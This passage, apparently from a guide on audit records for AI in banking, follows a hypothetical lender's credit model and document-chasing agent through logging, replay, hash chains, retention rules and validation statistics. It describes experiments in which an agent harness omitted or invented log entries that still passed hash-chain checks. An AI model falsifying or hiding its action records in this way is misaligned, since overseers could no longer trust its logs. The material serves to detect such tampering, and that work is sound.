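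Data lineage covers where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. Say Larkmoor drew 410,000 past loans from its ledger to train the model, removed 6,000 duplicates and 9,000 loans with no recorded income, and trained on the remaining 395,000. If the borrowers of those 9,000 loans defaulted unusually often, the model did not learn from those defaults. An examiner can discover this omission only if the bank kept the list of exclusions. The examiner can also compare loan numbers in the training and test data, since a model tested on loans it learned from will appear more accurate than it is.

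Lineage matters after launch too. If another department switches the income field from monthly to annual figures, every applicant seems to earn twelve times as much. The scores are then wrong, even though the model file and its hash haven't changed.

A change record lists what changed and why, who approved it, which tests staff repeated and when the change took effect. Comparing its dates with the event log can reveal the use of an unapproved model, which neither record would show alone. For example, if Larkmoor approved version 3.2 on 17 July but the log contains scores from that version starting on the morning of 15 July, an unapproved model scored about 1,600 applications over two working days.

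### A log for one loan and one agent task

Zhao distinguishes a system's configuration from the record of a run. From the configuration, an auditor can learn what an agent could have done, but only a run record shows what it did. The same is true of a credit model. The log for one of Larkmoor's applications might look like this:

| Field | Logged value | Use to an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Application and event number | A-48213, event 7 | Finding the file and spotting gaps in the sequence |
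| Time | 12 March 2025, 10:14:07 UTC | Matching the decision to a version |
| Model | Credit model 3.1, with file hash | Finding the exact model |
| Inputs | Income $4,150 a month, one missed payment, and every other value the model received | Rerunning the model |
| Input sources | Credit report number, retrieval time, hashes of the payslips | Checking the inputs against the originals |
| Output | F = −1.98, a 12.1% default risk | Comparing the score with a rerun |
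| Threshold and recommendation | 10%; refuse | Separating the score from the lending policy |
| Summary | Full text, provider's model version, prompt version, settings | Seeing what the underwriter read |
| Human decision | Underwriter's identifier, time, refusal | Linking to the record of the review |
| Notice | Reasons sent to the applicant, 13 March | Comparing the stated reasons with the model |

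The log stores the inputs themselves rather than a customer number, which would take up less space but point to a database whose contents may later change.

An agent needs a longer record because it chooses its own steps. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action. Suppose Larkmoor lets an agent chase missing documents, and it emails an applicant to ask for February's payslip:

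| Field | Logged value |
|---|---|
| Intent | Proposed action: email the applicant and request the February payslip |
| Policy evaluation | Rule on contacting applicants, version 4: allowed |
| Human approval | None needed under version 4; otherwise the approver, the request shown and the time |
| Execution | The exact message and recipient, sent at 15:02:11 |
| Effects | Mail server accepted the message; delivery number |
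| Context | Hash of the document checklist the agent read; live system, not a test |
| Code | Hashes of the agent software and the email tool |
| Delegation | Loan-file system assigned the task; permission to request documents only |

Recording intent separately from execution lets an examiner check whether the software did what the model proposed. Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for checks on the agent's actions and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search on the structured field returned only the correct event.

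The FSB suggests that a model's written reasoning can help explain its outputs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of the log because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and providers may forbid firms to log it. The exact action matters more to an examiner than the reasoning, because a customer receives an email regardless of the reasoning that preceded it.

### Reconstructing the decision eighteen months later

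In September 2026 an examiner picks application A-48213 and asks Larkmoor to reproduce the refusal. Staff find in the log that version 3.1 scored the application. They take the model file from the archive, check its hash, install the listed software libraries and feed in the logged inputs. The model returns −1.98, or 12.1%, which is above the 10% threshold. The examiner now knows that this model produces the logged recommendation from these inputs.

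This works only if Larkmoor kept the inputs. If the log held just a customer number, staff would have to use the applicant's current details from the database. The applicant may have had a pay rise and cleared a debt since March 2025, so the model might now return 6%. A correct application of the bank's policy would then look like a mistake. One remedy is a bitemporal database, which stores both the date a fact applied and the date the bank learned it.

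The summary is harder to reproduce. The provider may have retired the language model, in which case Larkmoor can't rerun it, however good its records are. Even if the model is still available, it may write a different summary.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), two IBM researchers, measured in *LLM Output Drift* how often language models give the same output when a task is repeated. They gave five models financial tasks, such as answering questions from company filings, and ran each task 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave identical outputs every time. The outputs of a model with 120 billion parameters matched only 12.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. Those of two other models matched 75% and 56% of the time on questions about filings.

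A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change how the computer splits up and rounds its calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two closely ranked words the model picks, which then affects the rest of the text. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

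Khatchadourian and Franco kept the version of the document collection and the passages behind each answer, so that someone could replay the answer months later even if the source documents had changed. This logging practice is more useful than their conclusion that small models suit regulated work better. That conclusion goes too far, since five models are too few to separate the effect of size from how each provider runs its model, and a model can repeat the same error every time.

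To find out whether the underwriter saw a wrong income figure, the examiner needs the summary text the underwriter read and the payslips behind it. Larkmoor can supply both if it saved them, even if the model no longer exists. The examiner usually doesn't need the model to generate the same summary again.

Replaying an agent can mean different tests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes rerunning an agent against live tools, whose data may have changed, from rerunning it against frozen copies of the original tool responses. If Larkmoor's agent is rerun against live tools in September 2026 and finds the February payslip already on file, it won't send the email. That result doesn't show how the agent behaved in March 2025. To test that, the bank needs to have saved the checklist as the agent saw it then. Staff also have to decide what counts as a match, because two runs can reach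 the same decision through different steps.

### How a hash chain reveals a changed record

The replay rests on logged inputs that somebody at Larkmoor could have edited. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each new record, the logging software joins the previous chain value to the record and hashes the two together:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by record i)

H is the hash function and h(i) is the chain value after record i. Each value therefore depends on every earlier record.

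The effect is easier to see with a toy rule in place of SHA-256. Multiply the previous value by 31, add 17 times the new score, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts at 1. Suppose the borrower in record 2, whom the model gave a 4% risk, has defaulted, and someone changes the score to 14% to make the model look better:

| Record | Original score | Original chain value | Chain value after the edit |
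|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 4, later changed to 14 | 78 | 54 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 58 |

An examiner who recomputes the chain gets 54 at record 2, but the log still holds 78. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions. Its checking software reports the first break in the chain and whether it comes from a missing number, a wrong link or altered contents.

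A dishonest administrator could replace all the later values too, so that the log ends in 58 and passes the check. To catch this, the bank has to deposit chain values with someone it doesn't control. Under a standard called RFC 3161, a timestamping service receives a hash and returns a signed token with the time. The service never sees the records. If Larkmoor had obtained a token for 36 on the evening of 12 March, a chain ending in 58 would not match it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that keeps its own append-only log. Records added since the last timestamp can also still be rewritten.

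Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date. American broker-dealers must keep electronic records either in this form or with an audit trail that lets them recreate an altered or deleted original. Write-once storage preserves the readable record, whereas an outside timestamp covers only its hash, from which a bank can't recover a lost record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. A hash chain caught every reordering but missed edits and deletions of the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Sealing events in batches of 100 caught those changes too. They also needed the outside record, in this case a public blockchain, to catch a second, internally consistent version of the history.

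The whole system added about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Outside anchoring was projected to cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network, but $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. If Larkmoor logged ten events for each of its 200,000 applications, a year's log would be about one gigabyte, excluding payslips and other documents, and cost $46 to anchor on the cheap network. But a bank has little need for a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that write-once storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed on an auditor.

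### Why an intact log can still be false

If the software logs a score of 4% when the model returned 14%, the hash chain protects the false score just as well as it would have protected the true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent in *Hearsay*. They made the harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

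Such gaps also occur without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model requests several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. Dai and colleagues also had a language model inspect the code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

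Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Comparing logs with a separate record of the traffic between harness and model worked far better. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean logs.

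Zhao proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose an agent sends two emails with approval and logs both. In another possible history, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second history, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong in the first, so the reader can safely conclude only that the log isn't enough to tell. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed log would also be identical in both histories.

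Zhao's argument assumes that the firm may omit actions but never invents them. That assumption is generous to the firm, and an examiner needs the second record even more if the firm is less honest than that. Disproving a claim takes less evidence than proving it. A single email on the mail server with no matching approval in a complete approval log is enough.

Banks already have a second record of much of what they do. Larkmoor can compare its log with the credit bureau's list of reports supplied, the mail server's record of deliveries and the number of requests on the language model vendor's bill. If the vendor charged for 212,000 summaries and the log contains 200,000, the bank has 12,000 requests to explain. Some may be retries, but staff would have to check.

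### Proving a test result without handing over the model

Cryptographers are working on the related problem of proving that a secret model achieved a stated test result. The main tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a company could use one to prove that its model meets an accuracy or fairness threshold on a given test dataset while keeping the model private. In principle, Larkmoor's vendor could publish a hash of its language model and then prove that the model with that hash got a certain score.

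Proofs for small models already take little time. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), proving that a small image classifier's error measure was below a threshold took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, and checking the proof took about 0.3 seconds. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), proofs for image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters took from under a second to several seconds. These were neural networks, so the figures don't carry over directly to Larkmoor's decision trees.

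For language models, proving that an output was computed correctly can take far longer than producing it. According to *zkComposer* (2026), an earlier system called zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds on a 192-core machine to prove that a model had correctly produced 64 tokens (words or word fragments), about 1,560 times the 0.095 seconds it took to produce them. Checking a proof can also be slow. In *NanoZK* (2026), it took 41 seconds for a small 12-layer model, or 4 seconds when 12 processing threads shared the work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are sums of separate benchmarks for each type of operation, and sharing the hardware with other users slowed some runs by up to 70 times. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of this kind as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them.

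Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the processor hashes the loaded code and signs a report containing the hash, which an outsider can check remotely. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests of language models. Its prototype was slow and expensive, but using suitable graphics chips would probably bring the cost down to about five times that of an ordinary run. The parties have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon's cloud business.

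Neither technique offers much for Larkmoor's own credit model, since an OCC examiner can ask for the file. They would be more useful between the bank and its language model vendor, which has reasons to keep its model secret. But the proof would cover only the chosen test. A vendor could prove an excellent score on clean sample payslips, and that wouldn't show how well the model reads the blurred photographs Larkmoor's applicants send in.

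### How long to keep the records

No single retention period covers an AI system. Firms have to apply rules that regulators wrote for loans, trades and customer communications. FINOS's *Regulatory Compliance and Oversight*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, states that AI interactions, recommendations and outputs fall under the record-keeping requirements of SEC Rule 17a-4, the EU's MiFID II and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. The main minimum periods are:

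| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Credit applications and the information used to evaluate them | 25 months after notice of the decision for consumers; generally 12 months for businesses |
| US Bank Secrecy Act rules | Suspicious activity reports and supporting documents | 5 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' records and communications | 3 or 6 years for most records |
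| SEC Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers' books and records | 5 years for most records |
| EU MiFID II | Investment firms' recorded client communications | 5 years, or up to 7 if the regulator asks |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk systems' logs; technical documentation | 6 months; 10 years |

Larkmoor told applicant A-48213 of the refusal on 13 March 2025, so Regulation B requires it to keep the application until April 2027, or longer if it learns of an investigation. It probably has to keep the AI summary too, as information used to evaluate the application. The regulation doesn't expressly require the bank to keep the model file, but nobody can rerun the score without it. A sensible bank would keep each model version for at least as long as it keeps the last application that version scored.

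A borrower with a five-year loan may also default long after the 25 months are up. If Larkmoor has deleted the original score by then, it can't include that loan when it checks its predictions.

Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long firms can keep records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids firms from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased. That right doesn't apply while another EU or national law obliges the firm to keep the data, so the conflict begins when the legally required retention period ends. A milder US federal rule generally requires nonbank lenders to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to provide a product or service, unless they have a legal or legitimate business reason to keep it.

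Deleting an old record would normally break a hash chain. The *aiAuthZ* design avoids this by chaining hashes of the sensitive contents and storing the encrypted contents separately. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents and adds a record of the erasure to the chain, which can still be verified. An examiner can still confirm that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but can no longer read the applicant's payslip.

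It is uncertain whether this satisfies the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose system erases data by destroying encryption keys, warn that it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can identify someone. Hashes can also leak information. If Larkmoor hashed a monthly salary by itself, anyone could hash every whole-dollar figure up to $50,000 and look for a match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank destroys that number along with the data.

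The bank can set different retention periods for different fields. It could delete payslips and summaries when the legal minimum ends, and keep the score, model version, loan type and repayment outcome under a random identifier until the loan ends. An examiner in 2030 could then recompute the model's error rate on loans from March 2025, but couldn't reconstruct why the bank turned down a particular applicant.

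## Accuracy records for models that predict

Larkmoor's credit model predicts default within 12 months, so in March 2026 an examiner could start checking its March 2025 scores against repayments. The language model's summaries need other kinds of tests.

### What goes into a usable test report

Suppose Larkmoor's validators test version 3.1 of the credit model in May 2026, on personal loans from the first quarter of 2025. An examiner could use their report if it had these entries:

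| Entry | Larkmoor's report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommending approval or refusal of personal loans; not setting interest rates |
| System | Credit model 3.1, with file hash; 10% cutoff |
| Test population | All 10,040 personal loans from January to March 2025; the training data ends in 2023 |
| Exclusions | 40 loans to people with false identities, listed by loan number |
| Outcome | More than 90 days late, bankrupt or written off within 12 months |
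| Thresholds | Set on 9 December 2024: AUC of at least 0.68; defaults within 2 standard deviations of the prediction |
| Results | AUC 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.73); 240 defaults predicted, 300 observed |
| Failures | Default prediction outside its limit; too few borrowers under 25 to judge |
| Sign-off | Lead validator, 22 May 2026; use may continue until 31 July if developers correct the probabilities |

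If none of the borrowers on the 40 excluded loans repaid, including those loans would raise the default rate from 3.0% to 3.4%. Larkmoor can defend leaving them out, since a credit model is not meant to detect stolen identities. An examiner needs the list of excluded loans to judge whether all 40 should have been excluded.

The definition of default can change the result just as much. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Danish lender Nykredit and a definition based on European banking guidelines. That definition covers borrowers more than 90 days late on a material debt, as well as bankruptcies, write-offs and restructurings that cost the lender at least 1% of the loan's value. A bank that counted only write-offs would find fewer defaults among the same borrowers.

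The FSB generally prefers thresholds that a firm sets before it sees any outputs. These thresholds should separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a serious problem. If Larkmoor had waited until it knew about the 300 defaults, it could have picked a limit that 300 defaults would meet. The date on the test plan therefore matters, and an outside timestamp can confirm it.

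### Ranking power

The usual headline measure for a credit model is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid:

AUC = (pairs in which the defaulter scored higher + half the tied pairs) / (defaulters × repayers)

Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a model that ranks every defaulter above every repayer gets 1. Many banks report the Gini coefficient instead, which is the same measure on a different scale:

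Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Suppose two borrowers with scores of 12% and 4% defaulted, while three with scores of 9%, 3% and 2% repaid. The defaulter scored higher in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, and the Gini is 0.67. Halving every score would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict half as many defaults.

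### Calibration, and what an AUC can hide

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The predicted number of defaults, E, is the sum of all the borrowers' probabilities. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation around E) is

SD = √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all loans)

and the gap between prediction and outcome, in standard deviations, is

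z = (observed defaults − E) / SD

Larkmoor's model gave the 10,000 borrowers an average risk of 2.4%, so it predicted 240 defaults, but 300 occurred. If we treat every loan as having the average risk, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.024 × 0.976), or about 15.3. The gap of 60 is therefore about 3.9 standard deviations. If the model's probabilities were correct, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 10,000 tests.

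The validators can also break the result down by risk band:

| Average predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96% | 5,000 | 48 | 60 |
| 2.5% | 3,000 | 75 | 94 |
| 5.0% | 1,500 | 75 | 94 |
| 8.4% | 500 | 42 | 52 |
| All | 10,000 | 240 | 300 |

The prediction is too low in all four bands, by about the same proportion, so the order of the borrowers is still right. The gap in each band is between 1.6 and 2.3 standard deviations, which would not look alarming on its own. The AUC is 0.70 when loans in the same band count as ties. It would also have been 0.70 if defaults had matched the prediction of 240, band by band, so a report that gave only the AUC would have recorded a pass.

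The error affects who gets a loan. If actual risk is a quarter higher than predicted at every level, an applicant whose predicted risk is just under 10% has an actual risk of about 12.5%. Larkmoor is then lending to people its policy was meant to exclude.

The figure of 3.9 overstates the certainty, because borrowers do not default independently. When unemployment rises, many default at once. The 60 extra defaults may therefore reflect a bad year rather than a badly built model. The probabilities were too low either way, but the validators should look for the cause before choosing a remedy, because a permanent correction for a temporary downturn would later make the bank refuse too many applicants.

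A limit set in standard deviations also gets stricter as the number of loans grows. With a million loans, a prediction of 2.4% and an outcome of 2.45% would be more than three standard deviations apart, though few lenders would care about a difference that small. Larkmoor could add a second condition, such as a gap of at least 10% of the prediction, which the 25% gap here would meet.

Good ranking and poor calibration also occur together in real loan data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. TabPFN-3, a general-purpose model for tables that needs no retraining on a bank's own loans, had the best average AUC, 0.764. It underestimated the default rate in all 14 sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight,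 was too low by only 0.08 points on average, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Baesens and colleagues consider this bias less relevant to a model used to approve loans than to one used to manage a bank's overall risk. That is true if the bank approves the best-ranked 60% of applicants, but much less so at Larkmoor, where the cutoff is a probability.

### Errors at the cutoff and the missing applicants

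At a given cutoff, a credit model can make two kinds of error:

Missed-default rate = defaulters below the cutoff / all defaulters

False-alarm rate = repayers above the cutoff / all repayers

Larkmoor can't calculate either rate from the 10,000 loans, because all of them scored below the 10% cutoff. It learns more after raising the cutoff to 15%. Suppose it then makes another 10,000 loans scored below 10%, again with 300 defaults, and 600 scored between 10% and 15%, with 90 defaults. Among these loans, the old cutoff would have missed 300 of the 390 defaulters, or 77%, and turned away 510 of the 10,210 repayers, or 5%.

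A 77% miss rate may be reasonable, because a lower cutoff would catch more defaulters only by refusing more good borrowers. The right balance depends on what each error costs. If a default loses the bank $6,000 and a good loan earns it $700, lending breaks even at a default risk of about 10.4%. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) likewise criticizes plain accuracy for treating both errors alike, although a missed default costs a lender far more than refusing a good borrower.

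Nobody knows how applicants above 15% would have behaved, so the test population consists of people whom the model, or an underwriter who overruled it, judged safe enough. Credit specialists call attempts to fill this gap "reject inference". The bank can assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar details, but that is doubtful if underwriters refused them for reasons the data doesn't contain. It can buy credit bureau records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but these cover only those who found a loan elsewhere. Or it can approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which gives the best evidence but requires the bank to accept the losses.

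A test report should at least state how many applicants the bank refused and how, if at all, it estimated their outcomes. Otherwise, an examiner may assume that an error rate measured only on approved borrowers applies to all applicants.

Fraud models have a similar problem, since a bank investigates the transactions its model flags and may never hear about some of the fraud it misses. In the FSB's example, a credit card fraud model raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer frauds in initial tests than the older, non-AI model. The firm then looked for conditions in which the model worked less well, collected more outcomes to see whether the early results held up, and checked for discrimination against particular customers. The FSB gives no figures, so the example is useful as a test plan but not as evidence that such models work better.

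### Holdout, out-of-time and challenger tests

A model with hundreds of decision trees can fit chance patterns in its training data, such as a run of defaults among customers of one branch. Developers check for this overfitting by testing the model on holdout data, a random part of the data that they kept out of training. They must also keep the holdout data out of tuning, when they choose settings such as the number of trees. If they try 50 settings and report the best holdout score, that score is partly due to luck.

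In a July revision of its guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) clarified how the large euro area banks it supervises may use machine learning in the models that determine how much capital they must hold. According to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a note by the consultancy Management Solutions, the guide now in force (ECB, 2026) contains the same expectations. Banks must measure a model's performance on data independent of the data used to train and tune it. The ECB also warns against setting default probabilities with the same loans used to train the model, which may make the probabilities too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky.

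Holdout loans still come from the same years as the training loans. An out-of-time test uses later ones, which is much closer to how a bank uses a model. Brunholm and colleagues developed three models on 129,789 Nykredit borrowers from August 2017 to December 2019, then applied them unchanged to 177,338 borrowers from January 2021 to December 2024:

| Model | AUC, test sample from 2017–2019 | AUC, 2021–2024 |
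|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Functional model (logistic regression on daily account histories) | 0.900 | 0.890 |

All three lost less than 0.01, even though the later period began a year after the development data ended. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, fell for all of them, which is an improvement. This is probably because fewer borrowers defaulted, since the score tends to be lower when defaults are rarer. An examiner comparing Brier scores across periods should therefore also look at the default rates.

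In a challenger test, a bank runs a rival model, which may be simpler or more complex, on the same cases as its current model. If Larkmoor's several hundred trees are no more accurate than a logistic regression, they are difficult to justify because they are harder to explain and check. However, the test favours the current model because the bank has outcomes only for people it approved with that model's help. It doesn't know how the challenger's extra approvals would have turned out.

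The published comparisons mostly favour machine learning, but by small margins. In *A comparative analysis*, random forests, XGBoost and gradient boosting consistently beat logistic regression and single decision trees. Among Nykredit's borrowers, XGBoost beat logistic regression by only 0.003 to 0.004. The functional model's lead over logistic regression was statistically significant, but its lead over XGBoost could have been due to chance.

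Most of the functional model's gain came from better data. When Brunholm and colleagues gave it only month-end balances, its AUC fell to 0.892, which was not statistically different from logistic regression's 0.890. They did not give XGBoost the daily histories, which might have improved it too. Brunholm works for Nykredit, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the data is confidential.

The ranking of methods can also change with the number of defaults. Baesens and colleagues gradually removed defaulters from six large datasets. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, the gradient-boosted model CatBoost had an AUC of 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. At 0.25%, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 0.689 against 0.683. The tests used random splits of the data, so they don't show how the methods would perform on later loans. A bank with very few defaults has good reason to run its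 own comparison before adopting a more complex model.

The FSB describes a large international bank that tested a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to perform better than the non-AI model already in use. The new model did not consistently do so, including on stability, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. It was also more complex and harder to assess. The bank postponed deployment and kept the old model. A record like this is good evidence of a working control because the test changed what the bank did. If a bank's files show only passes, an examiner might reasonably ask which models failed.

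The ECB expects banks to justify a model's complexity by weighing it against the gain in performance and other benefits. Validators must test every capital model before first use and at least once a year after that, and machine learning models may need more frequent checks. Validators should pay particular attention to results on out-of-time data and examine how much the results depend on tuning and on randomness in training. The documentation should let someone else rebuild the model, so banks must store the random number generator's starting values (seeds). In some cases they must also store the order of the training records, because some methods give different results if it changes.

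These expectations apply only to capital models, and Larkmoor is an American bank that uses its model to approve loans. They are still a useful list of what a thorough validation file contains.

### Results for groups of borrowers

Validators repeat the tests within groups such as young borrowers, the self-employed or people in one region. This is difficult because most groups contain few defaulters.

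Of Larkmoor's 10,000 borrowers, 400 are under 25. Their average predicted risk is 2.4%, so the model predicts 9.6 defaults. If 12 of them default, the excess is 25%, the same as in the whole portfolio. But the standard deviation for this group is about 3.1, so the gap is only 0.8 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. About 2,600 loans would be needed for a 25% excess to average two standard deviations, and even then the test would miss it about half the time.

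The AUC is no more reliable. With 300 defaulters, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.73. With 12, the interval is about 0.53 to 0.87, so the model could rank these borrowers very well or little better than chance. The width of the interval here depends far more on the number of defaulters than on the number of loans.

Reporting only "no significant difference for borrowers under 25" would be accurate but nearly useless. The validators should give the number of loans and defaults in each group, with the interval. They can also combine several quarters to get more defaults, but they would then notice problems later.

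Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If the validators test 20 separate groups and the model is well calibrated for all of them, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will be off by more than two standard deviations. The report should therefore list every group they tested, including those that showed no problem. Otherwise an examiner can't tell whether one bad result reflects a real problem or chance, or whether the bank left out a group with an unfavorable result.

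Larkmoor may not know which applicants belong to some groups, because US law generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex on loans other than mortgages. Validators therefore have to estimate them from names and addresses, and errors in those estimates usually make real differences between groups look smaller. The FSB adds that bias is hard to detect when a firm can't access the underlying data, as often happens with a model it bought.

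### Monitoring after launch

Larkmoor has to wait a year for outcomes, so it also needs measures that work sooner. The population stability index (PSI) compares the current spread of scores or inputs with the spread at development:

PSI = sum over bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

Suppose the four risk bands held 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of borrowers at development, and now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The PSI is 0.022 + 0 + 0.014 + 0.035, or about 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major shift. This change therefore needs no action under the rule, although the share of borrowers in the riskiest band has doubled.

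PSI detects only drift in the incoming data, such as an income field that has switched from monthly to annual figures. The 10,000 loans from early 2025 have exactly the original spread, so their PSI is zero, even though 60 more people defaulted than predicted. The relation between scores and outcomes had changed, and detecting that requires data on outcomes.

How fast a model loses accuracy depends on what it predicts. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detector over four later periods. Its F1, a score that combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alerts that were right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A related measure that covers every possible alert threshold fell by 46%. Retrained versions did somewhat better but also declined. The fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13% between two of the periods, which makes fraud harder to find, but probably not by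 enough to explain such a large fall. Nykredit's credit models lost much less over several years, though the measures differ. A faster decline in fraud detection would make sense because criminals change their methods to avoid being caught.

A monitoring plan for Larkmoor might look like this:

| Measure | How often | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Daily | More than 1% of applications | Pause recommendations; repair the data feed |
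| PSI of scores and main inputs | Monthly | Above 0.1; above 0.25 | Investigate; consider restricting use |
| New borrowers 30 days late within three months | Monthly | 20% above forecast | Investigate without waiting for 12-month outcomes |
| Predicted and observed defaults | Quarterly, on loans 12 months old | Gap above 2 standard deviations and 10% of the prediction | Find the cause; recalibrate or retrain |
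| AUC | Quarterly, on the same loans | Below 0.68 | Run a challenger; consider retraining |

Recalibrating keeps the model's ranking and corrects its probabilities, while retraining rebuilds the model from newer data. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested rules for choosing between them on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Their rule does nothing when the data has shifted little. After a moderate shift, it recalibrates if calibration error has passed a limit. After a severe shift, it retrains, and also recalibrates if either calibration or ranking (measured by AUC) has failed. Compared with retraining every year, selective intervention cut the cost by about 73% and gave steadier results, but ranked loans modestly less well.

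The saving is less certain than it sounds. Rahman and Tabassum simply assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. They also set their limits using the same years they tested the rule on, so a bank that had to fix its limits in advance would probably do worse. The rule also recalibrates on the previous year's loans, but a real lender would not yet know all of their outcomes. Tracking ranking and calibration separately, with a different response to each, is sound whatever the exact saving.

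Larkmoor's ranking is intact, so recalibration is the natural remedy if the validators find that the change is lasting. The developers can add about 0.23 to F, the total the model converts into a probability. This raises the average prediction from 2.4% to 3.0% and keeps applicants in the same order. But it changes some decisions. For example, an applicant at 8.5% moves to about 10.5%, above the 10% cutoff.

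The bank may also limit the damage while it works on a remedy. The FSB mentions temporary adjustments to outputs, closer human oversight and restriction of the model to lower-risk uses. When a bank starts using a model before validation is complete, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the April guidance, similarly recommends documenting the limitations, restricting use temporarily, monitoring more closely, telling those affected and setting a deadline for fixing the problem.

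Some models update themselves as new data arrives. The ECB expects banks to justify using such models and to stop material changes from taking effect automatically. Banks must also watch for small updates that add up to a material change.

An examiner should be able to trace an alert to its fix. At Larkmoor, the monitoring software would record the calibration alert with its date and figures. The next entries would show who investigated, the cause they found, the decision and who approved it. A change record would then link the decision to version 3.2, which entered service in July, and to the tests that staff repeated on it.

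The examiner can check whether the model was recalibrated by running the logged inputs of a few August applications through the archived version 3.1 and comparing the results with the logged scores. If each logged F is 0.23 higher, the bank made the correction, but if the values are identical, it closed the alert without changing the model. Minutes of a meeting that "agreed to recalibrate the model" are not enough, because the developers may never have done it.

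## Accuracy records for language models and AI agents

Larkmoor's validators could check the credit model by waiting a year to see who defaulted. They would learn almost nothing about the language model's summaries that way, because a borrower may repay or default whether or not the model summarized their income correctly. To check a summary, someone has to compare it with the payslips.

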